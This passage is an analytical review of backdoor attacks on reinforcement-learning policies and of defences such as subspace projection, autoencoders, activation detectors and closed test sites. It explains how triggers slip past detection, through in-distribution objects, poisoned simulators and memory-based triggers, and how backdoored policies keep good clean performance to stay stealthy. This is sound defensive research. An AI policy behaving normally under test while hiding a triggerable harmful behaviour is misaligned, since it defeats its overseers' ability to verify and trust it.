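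Under Vyas and colleagues' definition, triggers fit the data expected from the environment, almost never arise naturally, and can be produced by the attacker on purpose. However, they describe their own trigger, the missing tile in Breakout, as something the game's rules do not allow in practice. By Ashcraft and Karra's stricter definition, it would be a simple trigger. The difference matters because a defender can be certain that something is wrong only when an observation breaks a rule the defender knows, not when it is merely rare.

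### Why projection keeps the missing tile

Bharti and colleagues' projection removed the white-square trigger from Vyas and colleagues' Breakout screens, but not the missing-tile trigger. Against the missing tile, the defence did not improve the score, however many clean samples it used. Changing the number of dimensions hardly helped, though the score improved slightly above 25,000 of the 28,224 dimensions.

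The days of computation that projection needed are a further drawback for a method meant for users who cannot afford to train.

The defence fails here because a subspace that contains two screens also contains the difference between them. When the ball knocks out a tile in ordinary play, the screens before and after differ by that tile and the movement of the ball. The safe subspace has to contain both screens, at least approximately, or the policy could not play on projected screens. It therefore contains the change "this tile disappears", and projection does not remove it. Projection can remove the white square because the corner of the screen never changes in ordinary play.

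A small example shows how projection can miss a trigger. Suppose a wall has only two tiles, one above the other, and the ball can reach the upper tile only after removing the lower one. Each state lists the lower tile first, with 1 for a tile that is present and 0 for one that is missing. Ordinary play produces (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0). The trigger is (1, 0), a gap above an intact tile.

The three ordinary states do not lie on one line, so the smallest subspace that contains them is the whole plane. Projecting onto the plane changes nothing, so the policy still receives (1, 0). The rule "if the upper tile is missing, so is the lower one" would detect the trigger, but it is not linear, and a covariance matrix cannot express it.

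Exposing the trigger would still not recover the state, because (1, 1) and (0, 0) both differ from (1, 0) by one tile. A defence that considers only the current screen has to guess between them. The previous screen would usually show which is correct, so RTS might do better here than projection, since a tile cannot vanish under the game's dynamics while the ball is elsewhere. But one tile is a small part of the screen, and a tile missing from the first observation would not violate those dynamics. Vyas and colleagues tested only projection.

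### Evidence from inside the network

Vyas and colleagues then examined the policy's neurons instead of the screen. They trained a clean agent and a backdoored agent in LavaWorld, with the cross of lava as the trigger. Both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 ordinary episodes. In the backdoored network, many neurons responded differently when the cross was in view than when the goal was, and the differences were statistically significant.

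The detector uses 10,000 clean episodes to set a range for each neuron it monitors. The range covers most of the neuron's clean activity, for example from the 2nd to the 98th percentile. During deployment, the detector counts the neurons outside their ranges and marks the episode as abnormal if the count exceeds a threshold. With the 2nd-to-98th percentile range, a neuron is outside about 4% of the time in clean play, so two or three neurons out of 64 would normally be outside at any moment.

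The best version caught 92% of the episodes with a trigger and wrongly marked 3% of those without one. This is good evidence that a backdoor can leave traces in the network even when its trigger is made of ordinary parts. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because Vyas and colleagues tried nine sets of ranges with 80 thresholds each and reported the best of the 720 combinations. They needed triggered episodes to identify it, and a user would have only clean episodes to choose from. The choice may not matter very much, since most of the nine versions had an AUROC above 0.95.

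Projection failed in Breakout, but the detector was tested only in LavaWorld, so the paper does not compare the two methods directly. The detection rate is for whole episodes, and it is unclear how often the alarm came before the agent stepped into the lava. Because the detector does not restore the state, Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a fallback, such as a human driver, after an alarm.

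The trigger in LavaWorld is a cross of real lava, so the observation is already accurate. If a recovery method repainted the extra lava squares as floor, even a policy without a backdoor might walk into them. Showing them as wall would be safer, because it would break up the cross and still keep the agent away. But choosing that repair requires knowing what lava does, which clean images alone do not show.

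### Measuring how much of a trigger lies outside the safe subspace

The missing tile shows that projection can fail, but it is only one trigger. In *ORAN-DEFEND*, Uddin and colleagues tried to measure when projection fails. Their policies control part of a mobile phone network. Each observation contains eight measurements, such as download speed, error rate and signal strength, for each of the last 20 time steps, or 160 numbers in total. The policy chooses between an action that maintains the quality of service and one that degrades it. The data come from a single recorded scenario, cut into 16,482 windows.

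Uddin and colleagues planted backdoors with four kinds of attack:

- **TrojDRL** tampers with the observations and rewards throughout half of the training episodes.
- **BadRL** tampers only with the steps where a wrong action would cost the most.
- **SleeperNets** changes the rewards after an episode has finished, for one continuous stretch of triggered steps.
- **Q-Incept** inserts invented experiences into the stored data that the policy learns from.

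In each case the trigger makes the network appear to perform badly, with lower speeds and more errors. Let Δ be the change this makes to an observation. For the main test, the experimenters removed the part of Δ inside the safe subspace E before showing the trigger to the policy, so the observation was

s + Proj_E⊥(Δ).

The defence estimated a 20-dimensional safe subspace from 2,048 clean windows and projected every observation onto it. It recovered 100% of the lost return for all four attacks and prevented at least 99.5% of the harmful actions. The alarm based on distance from the subspace had an AUROC between 0.98 and 1.00.

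The most important part of this result, the removal of the trigger, follows from algebra, because the experimenters placed the whole trigger in E⊥ and projection onto E removes everything there. The experiment was needed only to test whether the subspace estimated from clean data was accurate enough and whether the policy would act normally on projected observations.

Even this was an easy test, because the reward makes "maintain" the right action in every state, so a policy that ignored its input and always maintained service would get a perfect score. A defence that replaced every observation with the average clean one would therefore probably have recovered 100% too, despite discarding all the information in the observation. This may also explain why Uddin and colleagues got full recovery with as few as eight clean samples.

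The measured severity of the attacks also depends on the reward. Under attack, the return typically fell from about 0.17 to about −4.7. Most of that drop comes from a fixed penalty of 0.12 for each harmful action, which adds up to 4.74 over 50 discounted steps. When the experimenters set the penalty to zero, the return under attack was only −0.16. "Return recovered" therefore mostly measures how often the policy went back to choosing "maintain".

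### Triggers that overlap with the signal

Uddin and colleagues then showed the policy the whole trigger, s + Δ. They describe each trigger by its "energy fraction",

η = ‖Proj_E⊥(Δ)‖ / ‖Δ‖,

the share of the trigger's length outside the safe subspace. In physics, energy usually refers to a squared length, but this is a ratio of plain lengths. A high fraction can therefore hide a sizeable remainder. The parts inside and outside are perpendicular, so the share of the length inside is √(1 − η²), which the table gives alongside the published results.

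| Attack | Share of length outside, η | Share of length inside | Return recovered by projection | Return recovered by autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRL | 98.5% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| SleeperNets | 67.4% | 73.9% | 22.1% | 94.7% |
| Q-Incept | 45.2% | 89.2% | 0.1% | 96.0% |
| TrojDRL | 36.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

Recovery by projection falls as η falls, which the theory of projection predicts. Uddin and colleagues call η the sole predictor of recovery, but four results cannot support that claim. Even if η had no effect, four recovery rates would fall into this order by chance once in 24 times. The attacks also differed in other ways. Without a defence, BadRL reduced the return to only −2.21, compared with −4.65 or worse for the others, so it may have been the easiest to undo. The recovery rate for SleeperNets is uncertain too, because the paper gives 22.1% in one table and 7.5%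 in another.

There is also reason to doubt that any ratio could be the sole predictor, because the policy receives the part of the trigger inside the subspace, and the size of that part depends on the trigger's length as well as on η. A trigger of length 100 with η = 98.5% leaves a remainder of length 17.3, while a trigger of length 10 leaves only 9.3 even with a far worse η of 36%. The effect also depends on how strongly the policy responds to the remainder. And since users don't know the trigger, they can't calculate η before an attack.

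The distance alarm also failed on the three triggers that projection could not remove, with an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.62. TrojDRL's trigger tended to bring observations closer to the subspace, so triggered windows looked more normal than clean ones.

The triggers were nevertheless easy to recognise by other means. A small neural network that received checks of physical consistency and ratios between measurements separated triggered windows from clean ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00 for all four attacks. But such a network learns from labelled examples of both, and a user who has never seen the trigger cannot supply the triggered ones. The data therefore contain enough information to distinguish the triggers, but it remains unclear whether a user could detect them without those examples.

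The autoencoder comes closer to what a user could build, because it learns only from clean windows. It compresses each window to 24 numbers, then reconstructs the window from them. It recovered between 94.7% and 100% of the return, including for the three triggers on which projection failed. Adding projection after the autoencoder made little difference.

An autoencoder can succeed where projection fails because it can learn curved relationships. Suppose all clean states lie on the parabola (x, x²). The smallest subspace containing the parabola is the whole plane, so projection would leave the false state (1, 3) unchanged. An autoencoder that has learned the parabola could move the state back to a nearby point on it. An autoencoder could also learn the rule about the two tiles.

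These results are promising, but they come from the same easy task. The autoencoder only had to turn a triggered window into one on which the policy would choose "maintain", and almost any normal-looking window would do. It would also fail against a trigger that lies on the curve. If an attacker replayed a real recording from a day of network congestion, the measurements would all be consistent with one another, so there would be no inconsistency for the autoencoder to correct.

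Uddin and colleagues also estimated the safe subspace from data in which 10% of the windows contained the trigger. Against triggers confined to E⊥, projection still recovered 100%. Against the full triggers, recovery fell from 99.9% to 0% for BadRL and from 7.5% to 6.7% for SleeperNets, rose from 0% to 33% for Q-Incept, and stayed at 0% for TrojDRL.

The collapse for BadRL occurs because the trigger can easily rank among the 20 directions that the defence keeps. A trigger of length 10 that appears in a tenth of the windows adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 10² = 9 along its own direction, while a single measurement has a variance of 1 after scaling. The improvement for Q-Incept and the full recovery in the E⊥ test are harder to explain. In the E⊥ test, the contaminated subspace was nearly perpendicular to the clean one, tilted by about 79 degrees on average. Both results fit the suspicion that,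 in this task, many distortions of the observation are enough to make the policy choose "maintain".

### When nothing in the observation is false

So far the trigger has mostly been a false sensor reading. An attacker who cannot tamper with the sensors has to change the world instead, and AIhub's *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that this limits the attacker. Other drivers, for example, can influence what a car's camera records, but they cannot make a building disappear. This limit does little to help the defender, because whatever the attacker does put in front of the camera is really there.

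Bharti and colleagues motivate their defence with a trigger of this kind, a road sticker. A car drives normally until an attacker puts up the sticker, which the camera records correctly. Their formal model nevertheless treats the trigger as something added to the true state, as if it were a false reading. The two descriptions are compatible only because the sticker is irrelevant to the driving task. The true state can therefore be defined without it, and a defence that erases the sticker from the image recovers that state.

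This reasoning gives a test for when erasing is right. Let x be the suspicious object and s everything else. The object does not belong in the true state if, for every action a,

P(s′ | s, x, a) = P(s′ | s, a) and R(s, x, a) = R(s, a),

so that neither the next state nor the reward depends on it. A thin sticker on a dry road passes. A cardboard box of the same colour fails, because the car can hit it. The equations must hold for every action the policy might take. A box beside the lane has no effect on a car that drives straight on, but it matters as soon as the car swerves.

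If the policy observes only part of the world, an object that passes this test is safe to erase only if it also carries no useful information and hides nothing important. A stop sign exerts no more force on a car than a sticker does, but it indicates a junction that may still be out of sight. A sticker can cover something important, such as a lane marking, and the defence then has to infer what was underneath.

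A sticker that meets all these conditions should be erased, but projection may not be a good way to do this. In Breakout, a square in the corner of the screen stands out because that corner is always black. In images from a moving car, trees, shadows, road markings and other vehicles pass through every part of the frame, so clean images vary everywhere the sticker could appear. The sticker also grows and changes shape as the car approaches. To be removed, the trigger would have to lie outside the safe subspace at each of these sizes, and most of it probably would not. The road sticker therefore supports state recovery in general, but it gives little support to the assumption behind the subspace method.

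The printed floor patch that Huang and colleagues used against a wheeled robot is the closest real experiment to the road sticker. The robot can roll over the patch, so erasing it would do no harm. Recognising it is harder, because it covers only 16 by 16 pixels of an 84-by-84 image and the attack uses a family of patches that an image generator produces. The attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials with these varied patches, but in 43.4% with one fixed design. A defence that had learned to recognise one patch might therefore miss another.

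The robot's laser scanner could help to decide whether erasing is safe. The attacker cannot influence its readings, so if the scanner detects nothing where the camera shows a strange object, the object is probably flat. However, a scanner that sweeps at a single height would also miss a low step or a cable beneath its beam. A robot with only a camera has no such independent evidence.

### Objects that the robot might touch

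A trigger is harder to tell apart from an ordinary state when it is a solid object. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used common workshop objects as triggers for two commercial robot arms that had learned from human demonstrations. With the object at the edge of the worktable, the arm dropped a screw or a roll of solder wire in 8 to 10 of 10 runs, depending on the arm and the task. Without the object, the same policies succeeded in 8 to 10 of 10 runs.

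Their defence first uses clean demonstrations to work out which parts of the image belong to the task. It then looks elsewhere in the image for areas that receive suspicious attention from the policy's network, and erases them before the policy acts. In the sorting task, the defended arm completed all five test runs with the trigger present, although the attack still counted as successful in one of them. With further training on clean data instead, the arm completed none of five. The defence slowed production only slightly, with 29 work cycles completed in ten minutes on a small onboard computer, compared with 32 without it.

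Erasing the object worked here because it was out of the arm's way. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could place the trigger on one of the task objects, which their defence does not check. Erasing something that isn't a trigger could be more dangerous than missing one. If a worker's hand appeared at the edge of the table, a well-trained policy might attend to it for good reason, and the defence might erase it.

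Li and colleagues also reconstruct the camera image, and they distinguish between preventing the attacker's action and restoring the right one. Across four tasks with one of their policies, the attack succeeded in only about 8% of triggered runs with the defence, and the robot took the right action in 74%. In the remaining runs, nearly a fifth, it did neither. Some of these failures were not caused by the trigger, since the defended policy also failed in about 14% of runs without one. The best competing method restored the right action in 34% of triggered runs.

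Li and colleagues tested a checkerboard, a round block and a red bottle cap as triggers, and the cap was the hardest to remove because it suited the scene. In-distribution triggers are therefore a problem for image reconstruction on real robots as well as for projection in Breakout. These robots follow written instructions and learned from demonstrations, so the numbers may not carry over to policies trained by reinforcement learning. Attackers can plant a reaction to an object in either kind of policy, as *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026) describes.

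In one attack that *TMT* examines, the trigger is a "toxic box" that the robot picks up and carries away. Erasing the box from the image should stop the robot from reaching for it, but the arm could still knock it over while reaching for something else.

How often a defence should erase unusual objects depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a fleet of cars meets 10,000 unusual objects on the road, including one trigger and 2,000 hazards the cars must avoid. These numbers are invented, but attacks are surely much rarer than fallen branches and lost cargo. A defence that erased every unusual object would prevent one attack and hide 2,000 hazards. To be worth using, a defence would have to distinguish triggers from hazards extremely well, which a filter that detects only whether an object is unusual cannot do.

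A defender could instead run the policy on the image with and without the object. If the two actions agree, the object doesn't matter at that moment. If they differ, the car could take the more cautious action. This would often help, but attackers can exploit caution too, for example with a trigger that makes a car brake hard on a motorway.

The same trigger may also be relevant to one part of a robot and irrelevant to another. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) simulated a four-legged robot whose high-level planner, a model that processes images and text, chooses where to go. Their trigger is a patch of small stones. When the robot's feet detect the stones, the planner starts sending the robot towards an object that represents a person.

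The foot sensors report the stones accurately, and the leg controller needs those readings to handle rough ground, but the planner may not need them. A defender could therefore give the planner readings from flat ground and leave the leg controller's input unchanged. Finding the trigger among ordinary bumps would be difficult because the attackers trained the planner to ignore ordinary bumps. In tests on recorded data, the planner ignored 92.5% of harmless rough contacts and responded to 76.25% of real triggers. Replacing the planner's foot readings all the time would make detection unnecessary, but the planner could then no longer choose a smoother route.

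### Opponents and other drivers

When another agent's behaviour is the trigger, there is often no way to leave it out of the state. In Wang, Javed and colleagues (2021), in *BACKDOORL*, the trigger is an opponent that stands still for a short time. They tested the attack in four contests between simulated robots:

| Contest | Backdoored robot wins, no trigger | Backdoored robot wins, trigger |
|---|---|---|
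| Race between four-legged robots | 49.9% | 23.8% |
| Race between humanoid robots | 47.1% | 9.9% |
| Humanoid runner against blocker | 49.9% | 17.0% |
| Humanoid sumo wrestling | 28.1% | 10.9% |

To remove this trigger, a defence would have to show the policy an opponent that keeps moving. But a normal opponent could move in many different ways, each of which gives a different "trigger-free" state. Whichever the defence chooses, the imagined opponent will soon be far from the real one. If a normal opponent covers 10 centimetres per step and the real one stands still for 30 steps, the two are 3 metres apart by the end, even if the defence has a perfect model of how opponents move. The policy would then dodge or attack an opponent that isn't there, and might run into the real one.

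The attack also exploits the policy's memory. Wang and colleagues trained a recurrent network to keep failing after the opponent starts moving again. In the contest between runner and blocker, the backdoored robot's win rate fell to 27.8% when the opponent stood still for five steps, and to zero when it stood still for 30. Accurate observations afterwards may not help, because the trigger's effect is already stored in the network's memory.

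A policy with a memory may have stored several triggered inputs by the time a defence detects the trigger. This is an extra problem for any recovery method that reacts late, including methods that correct false observations. The defender could reset the policy's memory, correct the recent observations and run them through the policy again before it acts. Most of the defences described so far correct only the current input, which is enough for a policy without a memory.

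Recovering the state is riskier in road traffic. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of one or more other vehicles as triggers for driving policies trained on recorded data. The attackers also train the policies to behave normally when paths only resemble the trigger, so similar paths don't reveal the backdoor. A defence that removed or moved those vehicles in the observation would hide real traffic from the car. It would be safer to leave the observation unchanged and correct the action, as Plan2Cleanse does by planning ahead, or to hand control to another driver.

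A defender may not know which kind of trigger to expect. BadControl, an attack by Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues on the low-level controllers that carry out a vehicle's movements, can be triggered by either patches on the road or a particular driving manoeuvre. Erasing the patches would be reasonable, but erasing the manoeuvre would be dangerous because it would misreport the position of a moving car.

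## Whether the policy and the clean data can be trusted

Even when a defence restores the true state exactly, the suspect policy still chooses the action, so every recovery method assumes that the policy acts well on clean states. Each method also assumes that the defender has trigger-free data from which to learn what normal states look like, whether through a safe subspace, a dynamics model or a denoiser. Supporters of detection and repair have reason to doubt that the policy acts well on clean states, but their own methods often require trigger-free data too.

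### Why attackers want good ordinary performance

A user who tests a policy and finds it poor will not deploy it, so the attacker needs the backdoored policy to perform well in tests. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) measure stealth as the average gap in value between the backdoored policy and an honestly trained one. They prove that their tampering does not change which behaviour is best on ordinary states, provided that triggered states never coincide with ordinary ones.

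*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* proves a similar result for attacks that keep every altered reward within the task's natural range, so scanning the training data for impossible rewards would find none. Q-Incept is the practical version of this attack.

Both proofs concern exactly optimal policies, which real training rarely produces, so measurements matter more. In six tasks, SleeperNets policies earned between 96.5% and 100% of the return of an agent trained without poisoning, while the trigger produced the attacker's action every time. These figures slightly favor the attack because they come from the better of two attack settings and count any ratio above 100% as 100%.

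In their later work on simulators, Rathbun and colleagues compared several attacks on Atari games, including their own new one, Daze. The table gives average scores without a trigger:

| Game | Honest training | Daze | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 17,322 | 18,052 | 17,749 | 17,194 | 17,113 |
| Frogger | 380 | 480 | 438 | 477 | 373 |
| Pacman | 629 | 592 | 457 | 525 | 428 |
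| Breakout | 477 | 466 | 456 | 490 | 495 |

Only Pacman shows a consistent loss, and this may be chance, because scores without tampering have a standard deviation of 237 there. The Q-Incept paper lists the same score of 457 for tampering with 0.1% of training steps, but 583 for tampering with 0.3%. Random variation between training runs probably affects the Pacman scores more than the amount of tampering does.

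### Backdoored policies that lose performance, and poor honest ones

Other attacks reduced performance without the trigger much more. In the *SleeperNets* experiments, a version of TrojDRL that could not override the agent's actions achieved only 26.6% of the return from training without an attack in a car-racing game. When Rathbun and colleagues adapted TrojDRL to Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, the policy's return without a trigger was 604, compared with 1,736 after training without an attack. An adapted SleeperNets attack lowered the return in a robot crossing task from 238 to 159.

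Rathbun and colleagues write that this last drop makes the attack easy to detect. It is easy for a researcher who has trained a backdoor-free policy for comparison, but the user of a downloaded policy usually has no such policy and might take a return of 159 to be the best anyone can do on a hard task.

A policy can also be poor without any attack. On Half Cheetah, honest training with two standard algorithms gave returns of 1,736 and 14,352. A user who downloaded the first policy and recovered every state perfectly would still get only 12% of the second policy's return. Repair methods that retrain on the real reward might improve such a policy, but state recovery cannot.

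### Backdoors planted through software or finished weights

In 2025 Vyas and colleagues studied two attacks that don't require access to the user's training run. One, TrojanentRL, compromises a software component that stores an agent's experience during training. Any policy trained with that component acquires the backdoor, even if the user retrains from scratch. The other, InfrectroRL, edits the weights of a trained policy and needs no training data.

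They ran 150 episodes per test and measured how much of an honest policy's performance remained when no trigger was present:

| Game | TrojDRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Breakout | 94.9% | 97.8% | 100% |
| Q\*bert | 78.0% | 89.5% | 85.2% |
| Space Invaders | 95.5% | 98.0% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 76.2% | 75.8% | 87.3% |
| Beam Rider | 90.0% | 91.3% | 94.4% |

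The losses evidently depend on how experimenters train the agents. Agents backdoored with TrojDRL kept 78% of an unpoisoned agent's score in Q\*bert here, but about 99% in Rathbun and colleagues' comparison.

On clean inputs, a policy edited by InfrectroRL performs like the original with a few neurons removed. Vyas and colleagues prove that this changes the return by at most

2 r_max · [ γδ/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ)) ],

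where r_max is the largest reward, δ limits how much the removal changes the probabilities of the next state, B measures the weights on the removed path, and σ is the spread of the policy's random actions. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 19,800 · r_max · δ. If rewards are never negative, no return can exceed 100 · r_max, so the bound is useless unless δ is below about 0.5%. The proof also covers only small networks with continuous actions, while the experiments used games with a fixed list of moves. The measured losses are therefore better evidence that the edited policies usually play well.

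These attacks weaken the case for repairing the policy more than the case for recovering true states. After repair with SHINE, policies with a TrojDRL backdoor scored 20.9 in Pong when the trigger appeared, but policies edited by InfrectroRL scored −20.4, close to the minimum. The results with BIRD were similar, at 20.0 and −19.9. Vyas and colleagues also argue, but did not test, that TrojanentRL survives any repair that retrains the policy with the same infected software.

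State recovery does not depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If it removed InfrectroRL's trigger exactly, the policy would return to its clean performance, which is 87% of the honest score in Seaquest and 100% in Pong. Vyas and colleagues tested only BIRD and SHINE, so it is unknown whether projection or prediction would remove this trigger.

### Good on tested states, or on every clean state?

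Bharti and colleagues assume that the policy is optimal on all clean states, including the rarest. Testing can show only that the policy did well on the states it encountered. The attackers' definition of stealth does not guarantee good performance on the remaining states, because it concerns an average. If a policy earns 100 in 999 out of a thousand episodes and 0 in the other, its average return is 99.9, and hardly any test of average return would reveal the problem.

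The assumption also doesn't cover states that an optimal policy never visits, and one missed trigger can put the agent in such a state. For example, an attacker could write a policy that drives perfectly in the middle of the road but steers into the ditch whenever the car is at the edge. The car never reaches the edge in clean tests, but a single trigger that the defence misses during deployment could push it there. Even if the defence then reports the car's position with perfect accuracy, the policy will still steer into the ditch.

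Recovered states can differ slightly from clean ones, too, and an attacker can exploit the difference. In Q\*bert, projection left a visible mark where the trigger had been, and the prepared attacker defeated this defence by training the policy in advance to respond to that mark. The theory's smoothness condition limits how sharply a policy can react to such a mark, but a user cannot ensure that an attacker's policy meets that condition.

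### How many clean episodes rule out a rare failure

Suppose a policy fails in a share p of clean episodes. The chance that n independent episodes all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For a tester to have at least a 95% chance of observing at least one failure, (1 − p)^n must be no more than 0.05, so n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3/p. The table shows how many failure-free episodes are needed, and how long the 95% test would take a robot running ten-minute episodes day and night.

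| Failure rate to rule out | Episodes at 95% confidence | Episodes at 99% confidence | Duration of the 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 2 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 21 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 208 days |

Even if none of Vyas and colleagues' 150 test episodes had failed, the results would rule out only failure rates above about 2%. A policy that fails on average once in a thousand episodes would still pass 150 in a row 86% of the time.

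Failures this rare can still matter. If a company runs 1,000 robots for ten episodes a day each, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 means about one failure a day. The calculation also assumes that the tester recognises a failure and that the test episodes resemble those in deployment, which would not be true of a car tested only in summer and then driven on snow.

Attackers have little reason to plant a failure that nobody triggers, because it gives them no control. They also have no reason to remove the rare failures that ordinary training produces. Their policy therefore most likely has about the same rare failures as a policy trained without an attacker, and state recovery would not fix them.

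### When the simulator plants the backdoor

Clean data usually come from the agent's training environment or a copy of it. With Daze, that environment is the source of the backdoor, because the attacker developed the simulator in which the user trains the agent.

In the main experiments, the trigger appeared in 0.3% of training steps in Atari games and 1% in robot tasks. The simulator replaced the agent's action with a random one in up to a further 2.3% of steps. The trigger then produced the attacker's action, or one close to it, at least 92% of the time in all nine tasks.

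Rathbun and colleagues conclude that clean data cannot be obtained in this setting. A safe subspace fitted in such a simulator could therefore preserve the trigger it is meant to remove. Their trigger in Atari games is a 6-by-6 checkerboard in the corner of the screen. If half of its pixels are white on a black background, its squared length is 18. When it appears in 0.3% of the samples, it adds a variance of about 0.003 × 18, or 0.05. In Breakout, Bharti and colleagues discarded only directions with a variance below 10⁻¹⁰. Even one triggered screen among their 36,864 samples would add about 0.0005, so projection would keep nearly all of the trigger. Contamination far below the 10% that Uddin and colleagues tested could therefore do harm.

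Triggered states in the data might harm a dynamics model less. In 50,000 recorded steps, the amount Chen and colleagues used for RTS, a trigger rate of 1% gives 500 triggered states. Because Daze shows the trigger at random moments, the model cannot learn to predict when it will appear and would mostly predict trigger-free states. But if the defender sets the alarm threshold just above the largest error in the data to avoid false alarms, the 500 triggered states raise it so far that the same trigger goes undetected during deployment. Setting the threshold so that 5% of the recorded steps exceed it would probably still catch the trigger, but it would raise more false alarms.

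A more careful attacker could make the trigger follow the simulator's rules. Chen and colleagues note that trigger designers have so far ignored whether a trigger breaks the environment's consistency, and they think it worth studying how a backdoor could evade a dynamics model. The simulator's developer is well placed to build such a trigger, because a dynamics model fitted to the simulator learns whatever rules the developer has written.

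Removing the triggered steps by hand would be difficult, because a trigger can look like the random noise and sensor faults that simulators often add to prepare policies for the real world. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can inspect, though they warn that inspection can fail.

Their conclusion about clean data is too strong for users who also have the real machine, because the attacker controls only the simulator. On the two real robots, the trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam that the experimenters hung from the ceiling. Without the foam, the robots' cameras delivered clean data. Someone who can train a policy could also train a new one in a different simulator, but the user in Bharti and colleagues' setting cannot.

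The rival methods also depend on a clean environment. *PolicyGuard* describes this as a standard assumption of backdoor defences and lists BIRD, PolicyCleanse and SHINE as examples, although SHINE was designed to learn from episodes recorded wherever the agent operates. If the simulator is malicious, a user who retrains a policy there to repair it would expose it to the attack again.

### Rare states that the clean data lack

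Data can be free of triggers and still be incomplete. Suppose a robot has an overheating sensor that reads 0 except in an emergency, when it reads 1. If no emergency occurs while the defender collects data, the sensor reads 0 in every sample. Projection then sets the reading to 0 at every step, as it did with the unused byte in Boxing, so a policy that would correctly shut the robot down never receives the warning.

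The formula for rare failures also gives the chance of this. If one sampled state in 10,000 contains the emergency, 2,048 independent samples miss it 81% of the time, and 36,864 samples miss it 2.5% of the time. Even when the data include the emergency, a defender who keeps only a few dimensions can lose it, because a rare event adds little variance.

RTS may replace an unfamiliar but accurate observation with a familiar prediction, and a denoiser may alter it. Sensor faults also produce unfamiliar inputs. In Rathbun and colleagues' experiments, bright objects made the real depth camera return zeros for parts of the image. A method fitted only on perfect simulated images would have no reliable way to tell whether such a gap came from a fault or a trigger.

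Detection handles rare events more safely than recovery does. A detector that has never encountered an emergency may raise a false alarm, but it does not hide the emergency, and a human or backup controller can respond. A recovery method could gain this advantage by passing essential safety readings unchanged to the policy or to a separate shutdown system. But an attacker who could falsify those readings might use them as a trigger, so this is safest for sensors that outsiders cannot reach.

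### Test tracks and test cells

Bharti and colleagues propose an enclosed track for cars, which is a practical way to get clean data. Uddin and colleagues similarly suggest running a phone-network controller in a test cell, a small network the operator controls, before connecting it to the live network. In both places the user decides who and what may enter, so even an attacker who wrote the policy would need access to the site to put a trigger there.

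This works well for many machines. Companies that operate cars, industrial robots or phone networks often test them on closed sites anyway, and using real sensors avoids the danger of a malicious simulator. Testers would also often discover a trigger left on the site by accident, because they would see the suspect policy misbehave.

However, a few days of testing do not cover much. Three days of continuous ten-minute drives make 432 episodes, enough to rule out only failures more frequent than about 1 in 145 episodes. The fence that keeps attackers out also keeps out stray animals, careless drivers and most other rare events the car will meet later. *PolicyGuard* mentions the difference between test and deployment environments as a limitation of its method and leaves the problem to future work.

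Testers can reduce this difference by staging rare events on the track, with dummies, obstacles, sprayed water and deliberately faulty sensors. For each event, they can check whether the policy responds correctly to the original observation, and whether it still does after the recovery method has processed that observation. The first check can reveal a poor policy, and the second can reveal a defence that erases hazards. Neither check requires knowing the trigger, but both cover only the events that testers think of.
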